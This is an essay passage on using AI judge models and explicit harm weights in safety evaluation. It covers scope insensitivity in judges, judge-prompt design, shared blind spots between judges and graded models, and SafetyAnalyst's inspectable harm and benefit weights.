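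The main argument against relying on AI judges is that, like people, they rate large and small amounts too similarly. But in Marks and Vollberg's experiments with sums of money, models' ratings became nearly proportional when the models received all the amounts together. This suggests that an AI judge should score a batch of harms together, with the numbers stated, instead of scoring each reply alone.

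The instructions given to a judge model also matter. Raiyan found that step-by-step reasoning can strengthen models' preference for one named child, so asking a judge only to reason at greater length about a harmful reply may increase its focus on one victim. Requiring it to estimate the number of people affected, the severity and the probability should make this less likely.

A prompt can't supply facts that an AI judge lacks. The scores from SHARP's three judges differed most on the reliability of information, which a judge must assess to catch a wrong dose. The judges may also share weaknesses with the models they grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a judge and the top-scoring model, although the researchers report that the ranking stayed stable when they left out individual judges. AI judges therefore seem better suited to doing the arithmetic consistently than to identifying which harms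 to include.

### When the numbers are guesses

Explicit weights raise the opposite worry, that an unchecked estimate could override raters' judgments. Someone at an AI company could guess that a certain kind of answer slightly erodes public trust, multiply that guess by 100 million users, and conclude that the harm outweighs anything a rater objects to.

SafetyAnalyst gives this worry some support. For a harmful request, it lists on average about 15 affected parties, about four harmful actions per party, and between three and four effects per action, or roughly 200 harmful effects in total. When people checked a sample, they called the effect plausible in only 54% of the ratings where they expressed an opinion. A sum of 200 guesses can look precise even if nearly half of them are implausible. Li and colleagues themselves caution that adding up harms and benefits will not be enough for safe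 decisions.

However, a reward model still has weights when they are left implicit. If it penalizes an insult eight times as heavily as a medical error, it is applying a ratio that nobody chose and few people could find. SafetyAnalyst's weights can at least be inspected and criticized. The fitted version counts a benefit at only 7.6% of a comparable harm, which led its developers to conclude that the safety labels they had used may give too little credit to helpful answers.

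Giving unlikely effects almost no weight protects users from far-fetched objections, but it also leaves out small, real risks that affect many people. A developer can do better by separating risks known to be small from those whose size is unknown. Researchers could measure how often people follow incorrect dosing advice and become ill. It is much harder to measure whether explaining phishing erodes trust in banks, so a developer has little basis for letting that possibility overrule raters.

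A rough measurement is often enough to rank two harms. In the example of the slur and the medical advice, the advice does more expected harm if it makes more than one reader in 300,000 ill for three days. A developer doesn't need to know whether the true rate is one in 1,000 or one in 5,000, but does need some evidence that it isn't one in a million.
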